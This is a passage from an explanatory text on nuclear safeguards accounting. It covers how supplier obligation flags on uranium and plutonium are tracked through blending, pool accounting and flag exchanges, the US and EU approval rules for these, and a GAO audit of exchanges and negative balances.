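An accountant should check both balances, because an entry can satisfy one and fail the other. Hembree's slides include a sample tally in which a facility enriches 40 kg of natural uranium and records 38 kg of enriched uranium and 2 kg of depleted uranium. The total weight is right, but the enriched uranium is listed with 1 kg of uranium-235, and 40 kg of natural uranium contains only about 0.28 kg. With tails at 0.25%, a plant would get less than 8 kg of product at that enrichment from that feed. The tally adequately illustrates the form's columns, but a company that filed such figures would be claiming over 30 kg of enriched uranium it could not have made.

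### Blending

Fuel fabricators often blend batches of different enrichment to reach the level a reactor needs. Suppose a fabricator mixes 600 kg of flagged uranium at 3% with 400 kg of unflagged uranium at 4.5%. Each batch contains 18 kg of uranium-235, so the 1,000 kg blend contains 36 kg, an enrichment of 3.6%. Half of the uranium-235 came from the flagged batch, so half of the blend is flagged under the rule for enriched uranium.

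| | Flagged uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 in it (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Before blending | 600 | 18 |
| After, divided by uranium-235 | 500 | 18 |
| After, divided by total uranium | 600 | 21.6 |

Dividing by total uranium would extend the supplier's conditions to an extra 3.6 kg of uranium-235. If the flagged batch were the 400 kg at 4.5%, the same method would apply the conditions to 14.4 kg instead of 18 kg. Operators could then reduce the amount of uranium-235 under a supplier's conditions by choosing what to blend. Dividing by uranium-235 changes the total weight of flagged uranium but preserves the amount of flagged uranium-235, which is the quantity that matters most for both fuel and weapons.

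That change in weight has to appear in the accounts. In this example, 100 kg of uranium loses its flag, but no uranium-235 does. Euratom forms use the code BR for this adjustment. In one of the European Commission's sample entries, a plant moves a total of about 270 kg of uranium from codes S, C and P to code A after blending, with zero in the uranium-235 column. An auditor who did not know the rule might take these lines for an error, since real uranium always contains some uranium-235.

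Blending natural uranium into enriched uranium has a larger effect. If a fabricator adds 100 kg of flagged natural uranium to 900 kg of unflagged uranium enriched to 5%, the natural uranium contributes 0.711 kg of the blend's 45.711 kg of uranium-235, or about 1.6%. If the isotope rule applies, as the British wording for enriched uranium suggests, the supplier's flag would then cover about 16 kg of low-enriched uranium instead of 100 kg of natural uranium. In the first step of such an entry, shown in the Commission's samples, a fabrication plant moves about 175 kg from natural to low-enriched, at its pre-blending enrichment of 0.71%. A BR line can then adjust the flags.

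The United States adds a further restriction by dividing enriched uranium into four bands instead of two. In *Meeting with NMMSS Users Community to Discuss Foreign Obligation Reporting Requirements*, Shoemaker (2022) lists them for the NRC as E1 (below 5%), E2 (5% to below 20%), E3 (20% to below 80%) and E4 (80% and above). US instructions require companies to exchange flags like for like, and a company needs government approval to reassign a flag from E1 to E2.

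This mattered little while ordinary reactor fuel stayed below 5%. Fuel companies now want to make fuel enriched to between 5% and 10%, partly for designs that withstand accidents better and partly for new reactors. An industry letter published by the NRC warned that blending across the 5% line would become common practice and that every reassignment would need approval in advance. For example, mixing 500 kg of flagged uranium at 4.5% with 500 kg of unflagged uranium at 7.5% gives 1,000 kg at 6%. The flagged share is 37.5%, or 375 kg, which still contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235 but has moved from E1 to E2.

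*Summary of the December 14th, 2021, Virtual Public Meeting* (Shoemaker, 2022) records that NRC staff recommended that a company make one request covering all the low-enriched uranium its licence allows. The industry preferred to move the E1 boundary to 10%, which would affect 26 reporting accounts, need NNSA's agreement and require the database to preserve records made under the old definition. The NRC was still collecting views in June 2022. The industry had also asked whether prior approval covered blending natural or depleted uranium with enriched uranium, and staff promised to clarify this. A fabricator planning either kind of blend should get a written answer before starting, because the flag calculation alone does not authorise the entry.

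Blanket approval seems adequate for blends that stay below 10%. The same amount of uranium-235 still carries the supplier's flag, and the product remains far below the 20% at which suppliers generally require consent. Separate approval for each blend would give the government earlier notice, but the transaction reports would contain much of the same information.

### Plutonium and spent fuel

Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons, and it takes its flags from the uranium in the same proportion. If half the uranium in a fuel assembly is flagged, half the plutonium formed in it is flagged too. If the fuel carries both Canadian and US flags, all of its plutonium carries both.

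A sample record in the Commission's 2005 guidelines follows a batch of fuel under code C. At the fuel's final discharge from the reactor, the accounts show a loss of 3,379 grams of uranium, including 2,689 grams of uranium-235, and a gain of 734 grams of plutonium, both under code C. If the fuel had been made from the half-flagged blend above, half of that plutonium, 367 grams, would be flagged.

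Plutonium forms mainly from uranium-238, but operators divide flags on enriched fuel by uranium-235. Before the BR entry, the flagged batch supplied 60% of the uranium in the blend but half of the uranium-235, so dividing by total uranium would give a different share of plutonium than dividing by uranium-235. After the entry adjusts for blending, the flag covers 500 kg of the 1,000 kg of uranium and 18 kg of the 36 kg of uranium-235, so both methods give 50%.

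Operators calculate the plutonium in spent fuel, usually from how much energy the fuel has produced, because they cannot weigh it inside a sealed, highly radioactive assembly. Under the European Commission's regulation, they must report the calculated changes by the time the fuel leaves the reactor's material balance area. If a fuel assembly goes back into the core for another cycle, the operator may have to reverse the earlier entries. The code C fuel had first left the core with 306 grams of plutonium, and the operator cancelled that entry when the fuel returned. Without that cancellation, the accounts would have shown 1,040 grams after the final discharge instead of 734.

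The uranium in spent fuel can also change category. Another sample entry moves 7,394 grams from low-enriched to depleted, at an enrichment of 0.62%. After such a change, operators divide any flag by total uranium. They also normally stop reporting the uranium-235, because the rules generally require isotope weights only for enriched uranium. One set of sample entries moves about 37 tonnes into the depleted category at 0.68%, just below the level in natural uranium, and a separate line then removes 253 kg of uranium-235 from the books. The material has not changed, but the account no longer distinguishes it from enrichment tails with less than half as much uranium-235. The equivalence criteria fill this gap if officials apply the tests of both isotopic composition and category.

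Flagged plutonium also decreases in storage because plutonium-241 decays into americium, with a half-life of about 14 years. Hembree lists this decay among the events that change flagged balances. The Commission's sample of mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium, contains 2,500 grams of plutonium, of which about 341 grams are plutonium-241. Roughly 170 grams, or 7% of the total plutonium, would decay in 14 years. A supplier comparing annual balances should expect this decline and query a balance that stays constant for decades.

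Mixed-oxide fuel is harder to account for once it enters a reactor, because its plutonium and uranium may carry different flags. The reactor consumes some of the original plutonium while making more from the uranium. Under British guidance, the method of calculation depends on the circumstances, so the operator and the authorities need to agree on one before the fuel is loaded. If they wait until reprocessing, they will already know how much material each method would assign to each flag.

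### Losses and unaccounted-for material

Processing plants lose small amounts of material in waste, discharges and equipment. They also find differences between their books and what they measure, which the industry calls material unaccounted for. This figure equals the physical inventory minus the book inventory, so a negative figure means the operator found less than the books show.

The Commission's guidelines include an example for low-enriched uranium under code A. The plant starts with 250 grams, receives 150, ships 125 and records a nuclear loss of 100. The books should therefore show 175 grams, but the operator measures 140. The plant enters −35 grams of uranium and −1 gram of uranium-235 as unaccounted for, both under code A.

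When a plant holds uranium under several flags, the operator can measure how much is missing but not which flag it carried, so the operator divides the loss in proportion to each balance. If a stock of uniform enrichment is 50% US-flagged, 30% Canadian-flagged and 20% unflagged, and an inventory finds it 2 kg short, the US balance falls by 1 kg, the Canadian by 0.6 kg and the unflagged by 0.4 kg. The operator divides gains the same way. For enriched stocks of mixed enrichment, the operator divides the difference in proportion to the uranium-235 in each balance.

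Without this rule, an operator could assign every loss to flagged material, and a supplier's balance would shrink each year without any export or consent. If the operator instead assigned every loss to unflagged material, flagged balances could eventually exceed the stock available to cover them. Sharing losses avoids both problems, but it also spreads the effect of a real theft or measurement failure across all suppliers. Each supplier may see only a small change in its own balance, so someone still has to examine the plant's total.

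According to DFAT, Australia's safeguards office makes its own estimates of process losses, nuclear consumption and plutonium production, and uses them alongside its partners' reports. The office can therefore question a total that looks plausible but does not fit the plant's type of operation.

### Pool accounting

A large store or fabrication plant may hold thousands of items, and assigning a flag to each one creates work without giving the supplier more control over the total. Pool accounting instead keeps one running total for each flag. Governments can agree to use it for material of equivalent quality in one or more material balance areas.

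The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator records an incoming batch under the flag it arrived with.
2. The operator then replaces this flag with a pool code in the batch's record and adds the quantity to the pool's total for that flag. Euratom forms use the change code PR for this entry.
3. While the batch is in the pool, the plant's ordinary reports show only the pool code. A separate account keeps the total for each flag and adjusts it for losses and other changes.
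4. When material leaves, the operator replaces the pool code with a supplier's flag, again using PR, and deducts the quantity from that flag's total. The shipment report then carries the supplier's flag.

A pool of natural uranium might develop as follows, with all quantities in tonnes.

| Event | Australian flag | Canadian flag | No flag | Pool total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
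| 100 tonnes arrive with an Australian flag | 300 | 300 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 150 tonnes leave with a Canadian flag | 300 | 150 | 500 | 950 |
| The plant loses 0.95 tonnes in processing | 299.70 | 149.85 | 499.50 | 949.05 |

The outgoing 150 tonnes can come from any drums of natural uranium of the right specification, including those that arrived with an Australian flag. The Australian total stays at 300 tonnes regardless. After the loss, the operator cannot send out another 150 tonnes with a Canadian flag, because only 149.85 tonnes remain in the pool under that flag.

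The Commission's samples show the entry step for seven batches of depleted uranium, about 58 tonnes in all, which a plant moved from code A to pool code Y on one day in January 2006. Anyone looking up one of those batches the next day would have seen only Y, and would have needed the pool's totals to find how much code A material the plant held.

A pool normally covers one category of material in one state, so natural uranium and plutonium belong in separate pools, as do fresh and irradiated material. British guidance also separates direct-use from indirect-use material. In safeguards practice, direct-use material can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation. Without these divisions, an operator could bring in flagged fresh fuel and later put the same flag on an equal weight of spent fuel. The guidance allows exceptions, such as for enrichment plants, which turn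 natural uranium into two other categories and so can't work within a single-category pool.

In the EU, an operator needs the European Commission's authorisation before using a pool. Under Article 20 of the 2025 regulation, the operator must apply in writing, giving reasons and proposing how the pool will work. The Commission decides case by case, according to the type of installation and its activities, and the method must comply with equivalence and proportionality. Once the pool is running, the operator must know the total for every obligation code at all times and send the Commission an electronic pool report each month. The Commission can withdraw its authorisation if the operator no longer meets the conditions. Under the previous regulation, the Commission and operators normally settled pool rules by correspondence.

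British operators apply to ONR and the energy department, which consult the supplier's government where necessary. Operators have to justify the pool, define its extent and explain how it will follow the accounting principles. ONR can also ask for a month-end summary of the whole pool by category.

Pool accounting makes the running totals more important than any batch record. If an operator enters 100 tonnes under the wrong flag, the pool's overall total still balances, and no drum or cylinder record will reveal the mistake while the material stays there. The monthly report will repeat the error until someone compares the flag totals with the original receipt and shipment records. Operators therefore need to keep those records for as long as the pool exists, even after the material has left.

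## Exchanging flags between two stocks

Within one material balance area, an operator can assign a flag to any equivalent drum or cylinder. Companies can similarly exchange flags between two separate stocks without moving the uranium. An exchange can avoid a shipment across an ocean, or let a fuel supplier deliver uranium under a flag it does not yet hold. It also applies a supplier's conditions to uranium in another plant, sometimes in another country, so governments regulate exchanges more closely than bookkeeping within one area.

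### Four kinds of swap

The World Nuclear Association divides uranium swaps into four kinds, according to what changes for each of the two lots, which normally both stay where they are.

| Swap | What changes for each lot | What stays the same | What each owner ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Owner | Place, origin, flag | A lot elsewhere, with whatever origin and flag it has |
| Obligation | Flag | Owner, place, origin | The same lot under a different flag |
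| Location | Owner and flag | Place, origin (the same for both lots) | A lot elsewhere with the old origin and flag |
| Origin | Recorded origin | Owner, place, flag | The same lot with a different recorded origin |

Ownership swaps mostly save transport. Suppose one utility has natural uranium at a European converter and an enrichment contract in the United States, while another has uranium in North America and an enrichment contract in Europe. If they trade ownership, neither has to ship its uranium across the Atlantic. Each also takes over the flag on the other's lot, so a utility that wants to keep its flag needs a location swap instead. The two halves of a swap can also happen at different times, as in a loan-exchange, where the borrower returns uranium with different characteristics months or years later.

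A flag is a promise about future use that any equal quantity of uranium can satisfy, whereas swapping origins would rewrite the history of where the uranium was mined or processed.

In practice, governments generally refuse origin swaps because they also use origin to restrict trade. In the early 1990s, cheap uranium and enrichment from Russia and other former Soviet states reached the market, and both the EU and the United States limited purchases. If a trader could relabel Russian uranium as Canadian, the Russian producer would still make the sale and the limit would achieve nothing. The Euratom Supply Agency therefore counts Russian uranium that an EU utility acquires through a swap as a direct purchase. In its 2015 guide, the association expected the American limits to end in 2020, but the United States and Russia extended them. A 2024 US law bans Russian LEU and any LEU that a company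 obtains in exchange for it to get round the ban.

Two owners whose lots are in the same place can get the same result as an origin swap without changing any record of origin. They first trade ownership of the lots, along with their origins and flags, and then trade the flags back. Each owner ends up with uranium of the other origin, under the same flag as the uranium it gave up. If the lots are in different places, someone has to transport them. Trade limits still apply to the change of ownership.

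### Substitution

Substitution means replacing flagged material with an equal quantity and quality of material that did not carry the flag before. It involves one supplier's flag, and a single operator can do it within its own stock. Suppose a fabricator holds 5 tonnes of Canadian-flagged LEU and 5 tonnes of unflagged LEU of the same enrichment, and a customer wants unflagged fuel. If only the flagged cylinders are ready for use, the fabricator moves the flag to the other 5 tonnes.

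An exchange changes the accounts of two stocks, usually held by two operators. If only one lot is flagged, its supplier sees only a substitution. If one lot carries an Australian flag and the other a Canadian one, the exchange amounts to two substitutions, and each supplier's terms have to permit the one that affects its flag.

Some sources use these words differently. The World Nuclear Association gives "substitution" as another name for a flag exchange within one jurisdiction. The European Commission's 2025 regulation does not define "substitution", but its equivalence principle allows an obligation to pass from one quantity to another, and a separate article covers exchanges between two quantities. A company that relies on permission to "substitute" should therefore check whether it covers a trade with another company.

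### A worked exchange

Plant A holds 10 tonnes of Canadian-flagged LEU and plant B holds 10 tonnes of unflagged LEU, both enriched to 4.5%. They agree to exchange flags on 4 tonnes.

| | Canadian-flagged (tonnes) | Unflagged (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A before | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plant B before | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Plant A after | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Plant B after | 4 | 6 | 10 |

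If both plants are in the United States, they report the exchange on Form 741, which they also use for physical shipments. Under the NRC's instructions, plant A enters action code X to show that it is transferring a flag without moving material, and plant B accepts the flag with code Y. Each enters country code 32 for Canada, material type 20 for enriched uranium, 4,000,000 grams of uranium and 180,000 grams of uranium-235. Both leave the sections for batches and measurements blank.

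The form has no line for the "unflagged" status that passes the other way. The company calculates Plant B's unflagged stock by subtracting the flagged balance from the physical total. Hembree and Beacom, in *Process for Obligation Exchanges/Swapping*, their slides for companies that report to NMMSS, therefore tell the receiver to check that it has enough unflagged material of the same type to take on the incoming flag, and the shipper to check that it has enough flagged material for the exchange. A plant that skips this check can end up with a negative balance, which the next section covers.

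A single report can transfer several flags. In the slides' example, one facility gives another the Australian flag on 500 kg of uranium and the Canadian flag on 75 kg, both at 4% enrichment.

Canada's total across the two plants is still 10 tonnes, so the exchange does not appear in the annual balance that the United States sends to Canada. GAO found that most such reports do not give the number of exchanges. But plant A can now use 4 tonnes without regard to Canada's conditions, and plant B now needs Canadian consent before it sends 4 tonnes to a third country or has the spent fuel reprocessed.

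### When the enrichments differ

Now suppose that plant A holds 1,000 kg of Canadian-flagged uranium at 4.5%, and plant B has only 1,500 kg of unflagged uranium at 3%. Each lot contains 45 kg of uranium-235. They differ in other respects, including the separative work that went into them, which is the standard measure of the effort of enrichment. With the same symbols as before for the masses and uranium-235 shares of feed, product and tails, separative work is:

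SW = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

| | 1,000 kg at 4.5% | 1,500 kg at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 (kg) | 45 | 45 |
| Natural uranium needed, with tails at 0.25% (kg) | 9,219 | 8,948 |
| Separative work (units) | 6,871 | 5,717 |
| Effective kilograms | 2.03 | 1.35 |

The smaller lot took about 20% more enrichment work to produce, and anyone who wanted to enrich it further would start from a higher level. If the flag moves from plant A to plant B, Canada keeps its 45 kg of uranium-235, but its flagged stock falls by a third in effective kilograms, the safeguards unit that weights uranium by the square of its enrichment. If the flag had moved from plant B to plant A instead, the flagged uranium would have been more enriched, but Canada's conditions would have covered 500 kg less of it. Exchanging equal weights doesn't solve the problem either, because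 1,000 kg at 3% contains only 30 kg of uranium-235.

In the United States, the plants need the NRC's approval in advance. The 2015 industry guide describes this as a rule for exchanges between different enrichments. Under the current instructions, the plants need approval because the quantities differ. Both lots are below 5% enrichment, so they belong to the same material type, but the two sides of an exchange must be equal in quantity, and these lots are 1,000 kg and 1,500 kg. Hembree and Beacom also require the same isotopic composition and chemical form.

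The ordinary X and Y entries would not work anyway. They would have Plant B record 1,000 kg of flagged uranium containing 45 kg of uranium-235, which would leave it with 500 kg of unflagged uranium containing no uranium-235.

According to slides by Shoemaker, the plants' written request should give the proposed date, the element and isotope weights, the material types and flags, the chemical and physical form, the purpose and the accounts involved. Canada has agreed in advance to exchanges inside the United States, but only on the basis of equivalence. The association reports that the major authorities compare two lots by counting fissile atoms, and normally compare only lots in the same category and within a limited range of enrichment. The NRC would have to decide whether 3% and 4.5% enrichment are close enough, and might have to ask Canada. The two plants would probably save time by looking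 for another company with 1,000 kg at 4.5%.

If plant B were in another country, Canada and the authorities in both plants' countries would have to approve the exchange. If both plants were in the EU, the European Commission would decide.

### Who has to consent

The table combines the association's 2015 account with current US and EU rules.

| Government | Exchange within one jurisdiction | Exchange across a border |
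|---|---|---|
| Australia | No prior consent in the EU or the United States, provided that the lots are equivalent, there is an operational reason and the flagged material does not fall in quality | Case by case; a 1993 procedure applies with Euratom |
| Canada | No prior consent in the EU or the United States | Case by case |
| United States | No prior consent in the EU under the 1996 agreement; at home, none for like-for-like exchanges of natural uranium or LEU below 5% | Case by case, and only if an ownership swap or internal exchange would not achieve the same purpose |
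| Euratom | Authorisation for each exchange between two material balance areas | Case by case |

The EU counts as one jurisdiction, so a French and a Dutch plant can make an internal exchange. Now that Britain has left Euratom, an exchange between a British and a Dutch plant is between two jurisdictions and needs each supplier's consent. The US consented to exchanges inside the EU in the agreement whose 30-year term ran to April 2026, so an operator relying on that consent should confirm that it still applies.

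For exchanges across a border, the United States asks whether it would have approved the physical shipment, so that a company cannot use a flag exchange to get a result it could not have obtained by shipping the material under an export licence. This is one of five tests in the association's account. The others require that US controls do not shrink, that the situation in a particular country does not get worse, that quantity and isotopic composition remain equivalent, and that the exchange fits US law and commitments. According to Hembree and Beacom, officials generally approve an exchange if the physical transfer would be allowed, which suggests that this test usually decides the outcome. NMMSS marks every exchange with a foreign facility as an error until the NRC or the Department of Energy approves it.

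Australia used to refuse all exchanges across borders. After long negotiations, it agreed with Euratom in 1993 on a procedure for considering them case by case. Canada has a policy similar to the American one.

Under Euratom's own criteria in 2015, an exchange had to help the industry operate efficiently, respect the EU's international undertakings, involve material whose contracts were in order and keep enrichments within certain limits. It also could not reduce the quantity of material under the strictest conditions. Without this last rule, a company could use a series of exchanges to reduce the uranium under the most demanding supplier's flag, even if the total under all flags stayed the same. Whether an exchange meets the rule can depend on the unit used. Moving a strict flag from 1,500 kg of uranium at 3% enrichment to 1,000 kg at 4.5% reduces the quantity if the Commission counts uranium,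 but not if it counts uranium-235.

#### The current EU form

Article 20 of the European Commission's regulation has governed exchanges in the EU since July 2025. It allows an exchange if it meets the equivalence criteria of the relevant cooperation agreement and any specific conditions the Commission sets for it. The Commission must send its answer and any conditions within an agreed time, but the article doesn't set a number of days.

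The operator applies electronically on the form in Annex XVI, giving the two installations and their material balance areas, the proposed date, a justification of up to 256 characters and the total weight. For each batch, the operator also enters the element and fissile weights, category, enrichment, chemical composition, physical form, state (fresh, irradiated, reprocessed or waste) and number of items. The chemical composition and physical form must be the same for every batch in the exchange. The notes do not require equal enrichment, so the Commission has to judge any difference using the figures for each batch.

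The form also covers partners outside the EU, since an operator can enter a foreign material balance area if it knows the code. The operator may send batch and container numbers later, and the exchange does not have to match item for item. The operator must state how the material will be used after the exchange, which gives officials a chance to catch uranium that is about to lose its flag and be put to a use the flag forbade.

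Two of the 2015 criteria are clearly recognisable in the new text: the justification and the duty to honour commitments to suppliers. Neither Article 20 nor Annex XVI repeats the bar on reducing the stock held under the strictest conditions. The Commission could still impose it as a specific condition, and may have kept it as internal practice. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the 2005 guidelines remain guidance for operators until the Commission adopts new ones. An operator planning an exchange that would reduce such a stock should therefore ask the Commission first. Article 20 also omits the check on contracts, but that check is part of the Euratom Supply Agency's role in fuel supply, so there would be little reason to restate it in a safeguards regulation.

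#### Current US instructions

The 2015 guide found no published American procedure for flag exchanges. An appendix to the NRC's 2020 instructions contains one, which is stricter in some respects than the guide's short account. Companies need written approval to exchange flags on irradiated material. An exchange between a commercial licensee and a Department of Energy site needs written approval from both the NRC and the department, even if the two lots are identical.

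The appendix also says companies may exchange flags to meet a contract, but not to get around the country's peaceful-use commitments or to move a flag from useful material to waste. Suppose a fabricator has 2 tonnes of flagged uranium ready for use and 2 tonnes of unflagged uranium in process waste. If it moved the flag to the waste, the supplier's balance would still show 2 tonnes, but no usable uranium would remain under the supplier's conditions. The proportionality principle determines which flags the waste carries.

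### The American record

GAO counted 817 exchanges between US facilities from October 2003, when the current accounting began, to November 2015, or about 67 a year. Exchanges peaked at 107 in 2007 and declined steadily after 2011.

| | Share or number of the 817 exchanges |
|---|---|
| Made by NRC-licensed facilities | 802 |
| Made by Department of Energy contractors | 14 |
| Made by a licensee that also works for the department | 1 |
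| Involving LEU or natural uranium | 99% |
| Flagged material against unflagged | 99% |
| Australian or Canadian flag | 92% |
| Argentine, Brazilian, Chilean, Chinese, Euratom or Japanese flag | 5% |
| Several flags on the same material | 3% |

Only eight commercial facilities took part. Centrus Energy, formerly USEC, made the most exchanges. Until May 2013 it ran the enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which produced unflagged LEU. Company officials attributed the 2007 peak to high demand for LEU and the later decline to weaker demand and the closure of Paducah. Almost every exchange needs an unflagged lot on one side, so losing the country's only source of new unflagged LEU made partners harder to find.

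The companies gave GAO two main reasons for exchanges. The first was to meet utilities' requirements on flags. Utilities often sign contracts years ahead that specify both the delivery date and the flag, and an exchange lets a supplier deliver on time even if it doesn't yet have uranium under the right flag. Utilities also ask for unflagged uranium, or uranium under only a few flags, because they have to track each flag separately. The second reason was to avoid the cost and risk of transport. One licensee told GAO that it "could not operate" without exchanges.

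Department of Energy contractors made 14 of the exchanges, 13 of them to empty a vault at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, where the department was modernising a building. Once they had passed the flags to other facilities, they could move the unflagged material out of the vault. The other exchange transferred flagged plutonium to a facility at the Savannah River Site that was under IAEA safeguards. Three of the commercial exchanges, discussed in a later section, secured unflagged LEU for reactors that make tritium for weapons.

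The figure of 817 is a minimum. Companies also exchange flags between customers' accounts inside one facility, and they do not report these exchanges to NMMSS because the facility's total for each flag stays the same. GAO could not count them, though one licensee said they happen often. The figure counts transactions regardless of size, so it does not measure how many tonnes changed flags.

### What the 5% line costs

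A tonne of uranium at 4.9% and a tonne at 5.1% differ by only 2 kg of uranium-235, but the first is in category E1 and the second in E2, so companies need government approval to exchange their flags. According to Shoemaker's summary of a 2021 meeting, any change to flagged holdings of E2, E3 or E4 needs approval in advance. Two fabricators with identical uranium at 8% would therefore also need approval to exchange flags.

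Rounding alone can push an exchange's reported enrichment above 5%. GAO found two exchanges at 5.05% and 5.13%, which officials attributed to the rule that companies report whole grams. For example, 99 grams of uranium containing 4.9 grams of uranium-235 is enriched to 4.95%, but rounding 4.9 grams to 5 raises the reported enrichment to 5.05%. In response, officials planned an automatic check that would mark any such exchange as an error until NMMSS staff had consulted the company and manually overridden the check.

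The dispute over fuel enriched to between 5% and 10%, described in the previous section on blending, also concerned exchanges. In *Industry Comments on the NRC Public Meeting Discussing Foreign Obligation Reporting Requirements*, Ashkeboussi (2022) wrote for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, that work across the line would probably happen daily. A plant that blended every working day would need about 250 approvals a year, each for an entry that left the amount of flagged uranium-235 unchanged.

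Ashkeboussi replied that the NRC's proposal of a single request per company could work for blending, but that nobody had said how much information the agencies would want or how long they would take. The proposal would also divide licensees into those with approval and those without, and it was unclear whether companies in different groups could exchange flags. The institute's alternative, a line at 10%, would match an existing boundary between two of the NRC's security categories. The institute expected that few companies, if any, would have to reclassify material.

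That was too optimistic, given the 26 accounts that the NRC later identified. Moving the line would have spared the companies making the new fuel but created work for other holders.

Rowley (2023), in *Summary of October 19, 2022, Fuel Facility Stakeholder Public Meeting*, reports that one licensee obtained approval in September 2022 for all its planned blending up to 10%. The NRC and the industry both intended to keep using the NRC's procedure. The definitions of E1 and E2 stayed the same because changing them might have had unintended consequences for other licensees and would have required negotiation between agencies. Each company thus needed only one request for blending, instead of possibly one every day. Rowley records no answer to the question about exchanges between a company with approval and one without, so two such companies should get a written answer before they sign a contract.

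### Easier swaps or tighter control

The industry's main argument for exchanges is that they leave the same amount of equivalent material under each supplier's conditions. They also avoid transport, which costs money and exposes nuclear material to accidents and theft. The World Nuclear Association adds that heavy restrictions distort the market. Some utilities avoid flagged uranium where they can, or build up stocks based more on paperwork than on what the reactor needs. A utility may also need an exchange to put a whole reactor reload under one flag, because reprocessing companies ask for fuel under a single set of obligations.

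Delay matters as much as refusal, because a utility plans fuel deliveries years ahead and cannot include an exchange in that plan without knowing whether, or when, three or four authorities will consent. The association says that many possible exchanges never went ahead for this reason, though it gives no number. Companies rarely apply for cross-border exchanges because the procedure is slow and uncertain, and governments have had little reason to improve it because so few companies apply.

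The association proposes two rules. Under the first, governments would refuse exchanges that reduced the quantity or quality of material under the strictest conditions, much as Euratom did. Under the second, they would consent automatically whenever the companies could reach the same result by an acceptable combination of ownership swap and transport. The second rule resembles the American shipment test. Under the published American criteria, an exchange must pass that test but can still be refused, whereas under the association's proposal passing would be enough for consent.

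Governments are cautious because an unchanged total can hide a change in who holds the flagged material. Suppose an Indian utility held 100 tonnes of Canadian-flagged uranium and exchanged flags with a French utility that held 100 tonnes of unflagged uranium. Canada would still have 100 tonnes under its conditions, but all of it would be in France. Any IAEA safeguards on the uranium in India would remain, but Canada could no longer veto reprocessing of the fuel made from it. The American criterion about the situation in a particular country addresses this problem, which a check on totals would miss.

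If every government involved would license shipping the two lots, the industry could correctly argue that refusing the exchange would only add the cost of transport. But a supplier that considers the movement of its own flagged uranium from India to France is reviewing only half of the transaction. The other half, the movement of unflagged uranium from France to India, would need separate decisions in Europe and India, so automatic consent would be safe only if someone had checked both halves.

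Past abuse also made governments wary, including the Nukem affair of the late 1980s, a scandal over a West German fuel company discussed in a later section. But the risk varies greatly between exchanges. An exchange of flags on natural uranium for ordinary reactors between a utility in the EU and one in Japan presents little danger, and suppliers could give general consent for such exchanges in advance, as Australia and Canada already do within the EU. Individual review is worthwhile when an exchange would leave one side with unflagged uranium in a country that has a military programme, or with uranium whose reprocessing a supplier could no longer block.

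## Checking the accounts and correcting them

In the United States, staff of NMMSS, the government's nuclear materials database, check flags in several rounds. The first happens when a company files a report, and the last when governments compare their annual totals. Each round compares the entry with a different record, so staff may find a mistake that they missed in an earlier round.

### From the first test to the yearly report

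Software runs edit checks on each Form 741 when it arrives to verify that the report is complete and properly formatted. GAO counted 550 types of these checks. They catch typing errors and omissions, such as a missing weight.

Another 74 types of compatibility check compare the shipper's report with the receiver's. If the weights, dates or country codes differ, NMMSS staff contact authorised people at the sites and correct the record. This comparison is weaker for flags than for weights because the receiver normally copies the flag from the shipper. Suppose a plant ships 10 tonnes that belong under code 87, for Australia and Canada, but enters code 81, for Australia and Japan. The receiver also enters 81, so the reports match. The mistake shows up only if the shipper held less than 10 tonnes under code 81, because its balance for that code then falls below zero.

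The next check is the physical inventory. At least once a year, every plant has to reconcile its stock with the database, including its balance for each flag. Energy Department contractors report by 30 September, and NMMSS closes its September accounts by 15 November. If the figures disagree, staff look for the cause, and the plant may file an extra transaction report to correct them. Sometimes the cause is only timing, as when a receiver's report arrives before the shipper's. An inventory can confirm how much uranium a plant has and how enriched it is, but nobody can measure a flag, so for flags this step compares the plant's books with the government's.

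NMMSS also compares imports with the supplier government's notices and with the export records the supplier sent to the IAEA. The IAEA records help because they reach Washington by a different route from the notices. NMMSS kept the notices as documents until January 2012, and staff have recorded them electronically since then.

NNSA sends each partner a yearly report, which gives the national balance and the year's imports and exports of flagged material but generally omits individual plants and flag exchanges. If a partner expects 8 tonnes more than the report shows, based on its own records, it can tell that something is wrong but has to ask the US government where to look.

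### What the 2016 audit found

GAO audited these procedures between June 2015 and September 2016. Its auditors tested the records of all 817 exchanges between US facilities since October 2003 and compared the shipment and receipt data with the inventory records. They also visited an enrichment plant and a fuel fabrication plant, and interviewed all eight licensees and both Energy Department sites that had made exchanges.

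The auditors found faults in seven of the 817 exchanges, or less than 1%. Two were the exchanges slightly above 5% enrichment described in the previous section. In the other five, which took place between 2004 and 2009, the shipper and receiver had given different dates. The rules already required matching dates, but NMMSS had no automatic test for this until March 2013. Officials said that no mismatches had occurred since.

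This result shows that the two sides of each exchange nearly always agreed. It is weaker evidence that a plant had the material it was promising, and the auditors found more problems on that point. Of the 169 US facilities with flagged material, 17 (15 NRC licensees and two Energy Department sites) had carried a negative obligation balance at some point between reconciliations.

### Writing the cheque before the deposit

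A facility has a negative balance when it has transferred more flagged or unflagged material of a kind than it holds. GAO compares this to writing a cheque expecting a deposit to arrive in time to cover it. Officials attributed six of the 17 cases to business practice. Enrichment and fabrication plants sometimes have to deliver uranium under a particular flag before they have received any with that flag. They deliver on time, carry a negative balance for some months and cover it from a later shipment.

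Officials attributed the other 11 cases to the gap between the shipper's one-day reporting deadline and the receiver's ten-day deadline. If a plant acquires a Canadian flag on Monday and passes it on the next day, NMMSS may have the outgoing report by Wednesday but may not receive the incoming one until more than a week later. Until then, the plant appears to have passed on a flag it didn't have.

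One of the 11 cases doesn't fit that explanation. An NRC-licensed facility had a negative balance of foreign-flagged LEU for about 18 months, from February 2006 to August 2007. NMMSS reconciled the facility's accounts twice a year, so the negative balance spanned three reconciliation periods. The facility's representatives told GAO that it had assigned too many flags to its shipments. It eventually obtained the missing flags through an exchange with another company.

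The risk to the supplier depends on which kind of material is short. In the two cases below, a plant starts with 10 tonnes of LEU and delivers 5 tonnes to a domestic customer.

| | Too little flagged uranium | Too little unflagged uranium |
|---|---|---|
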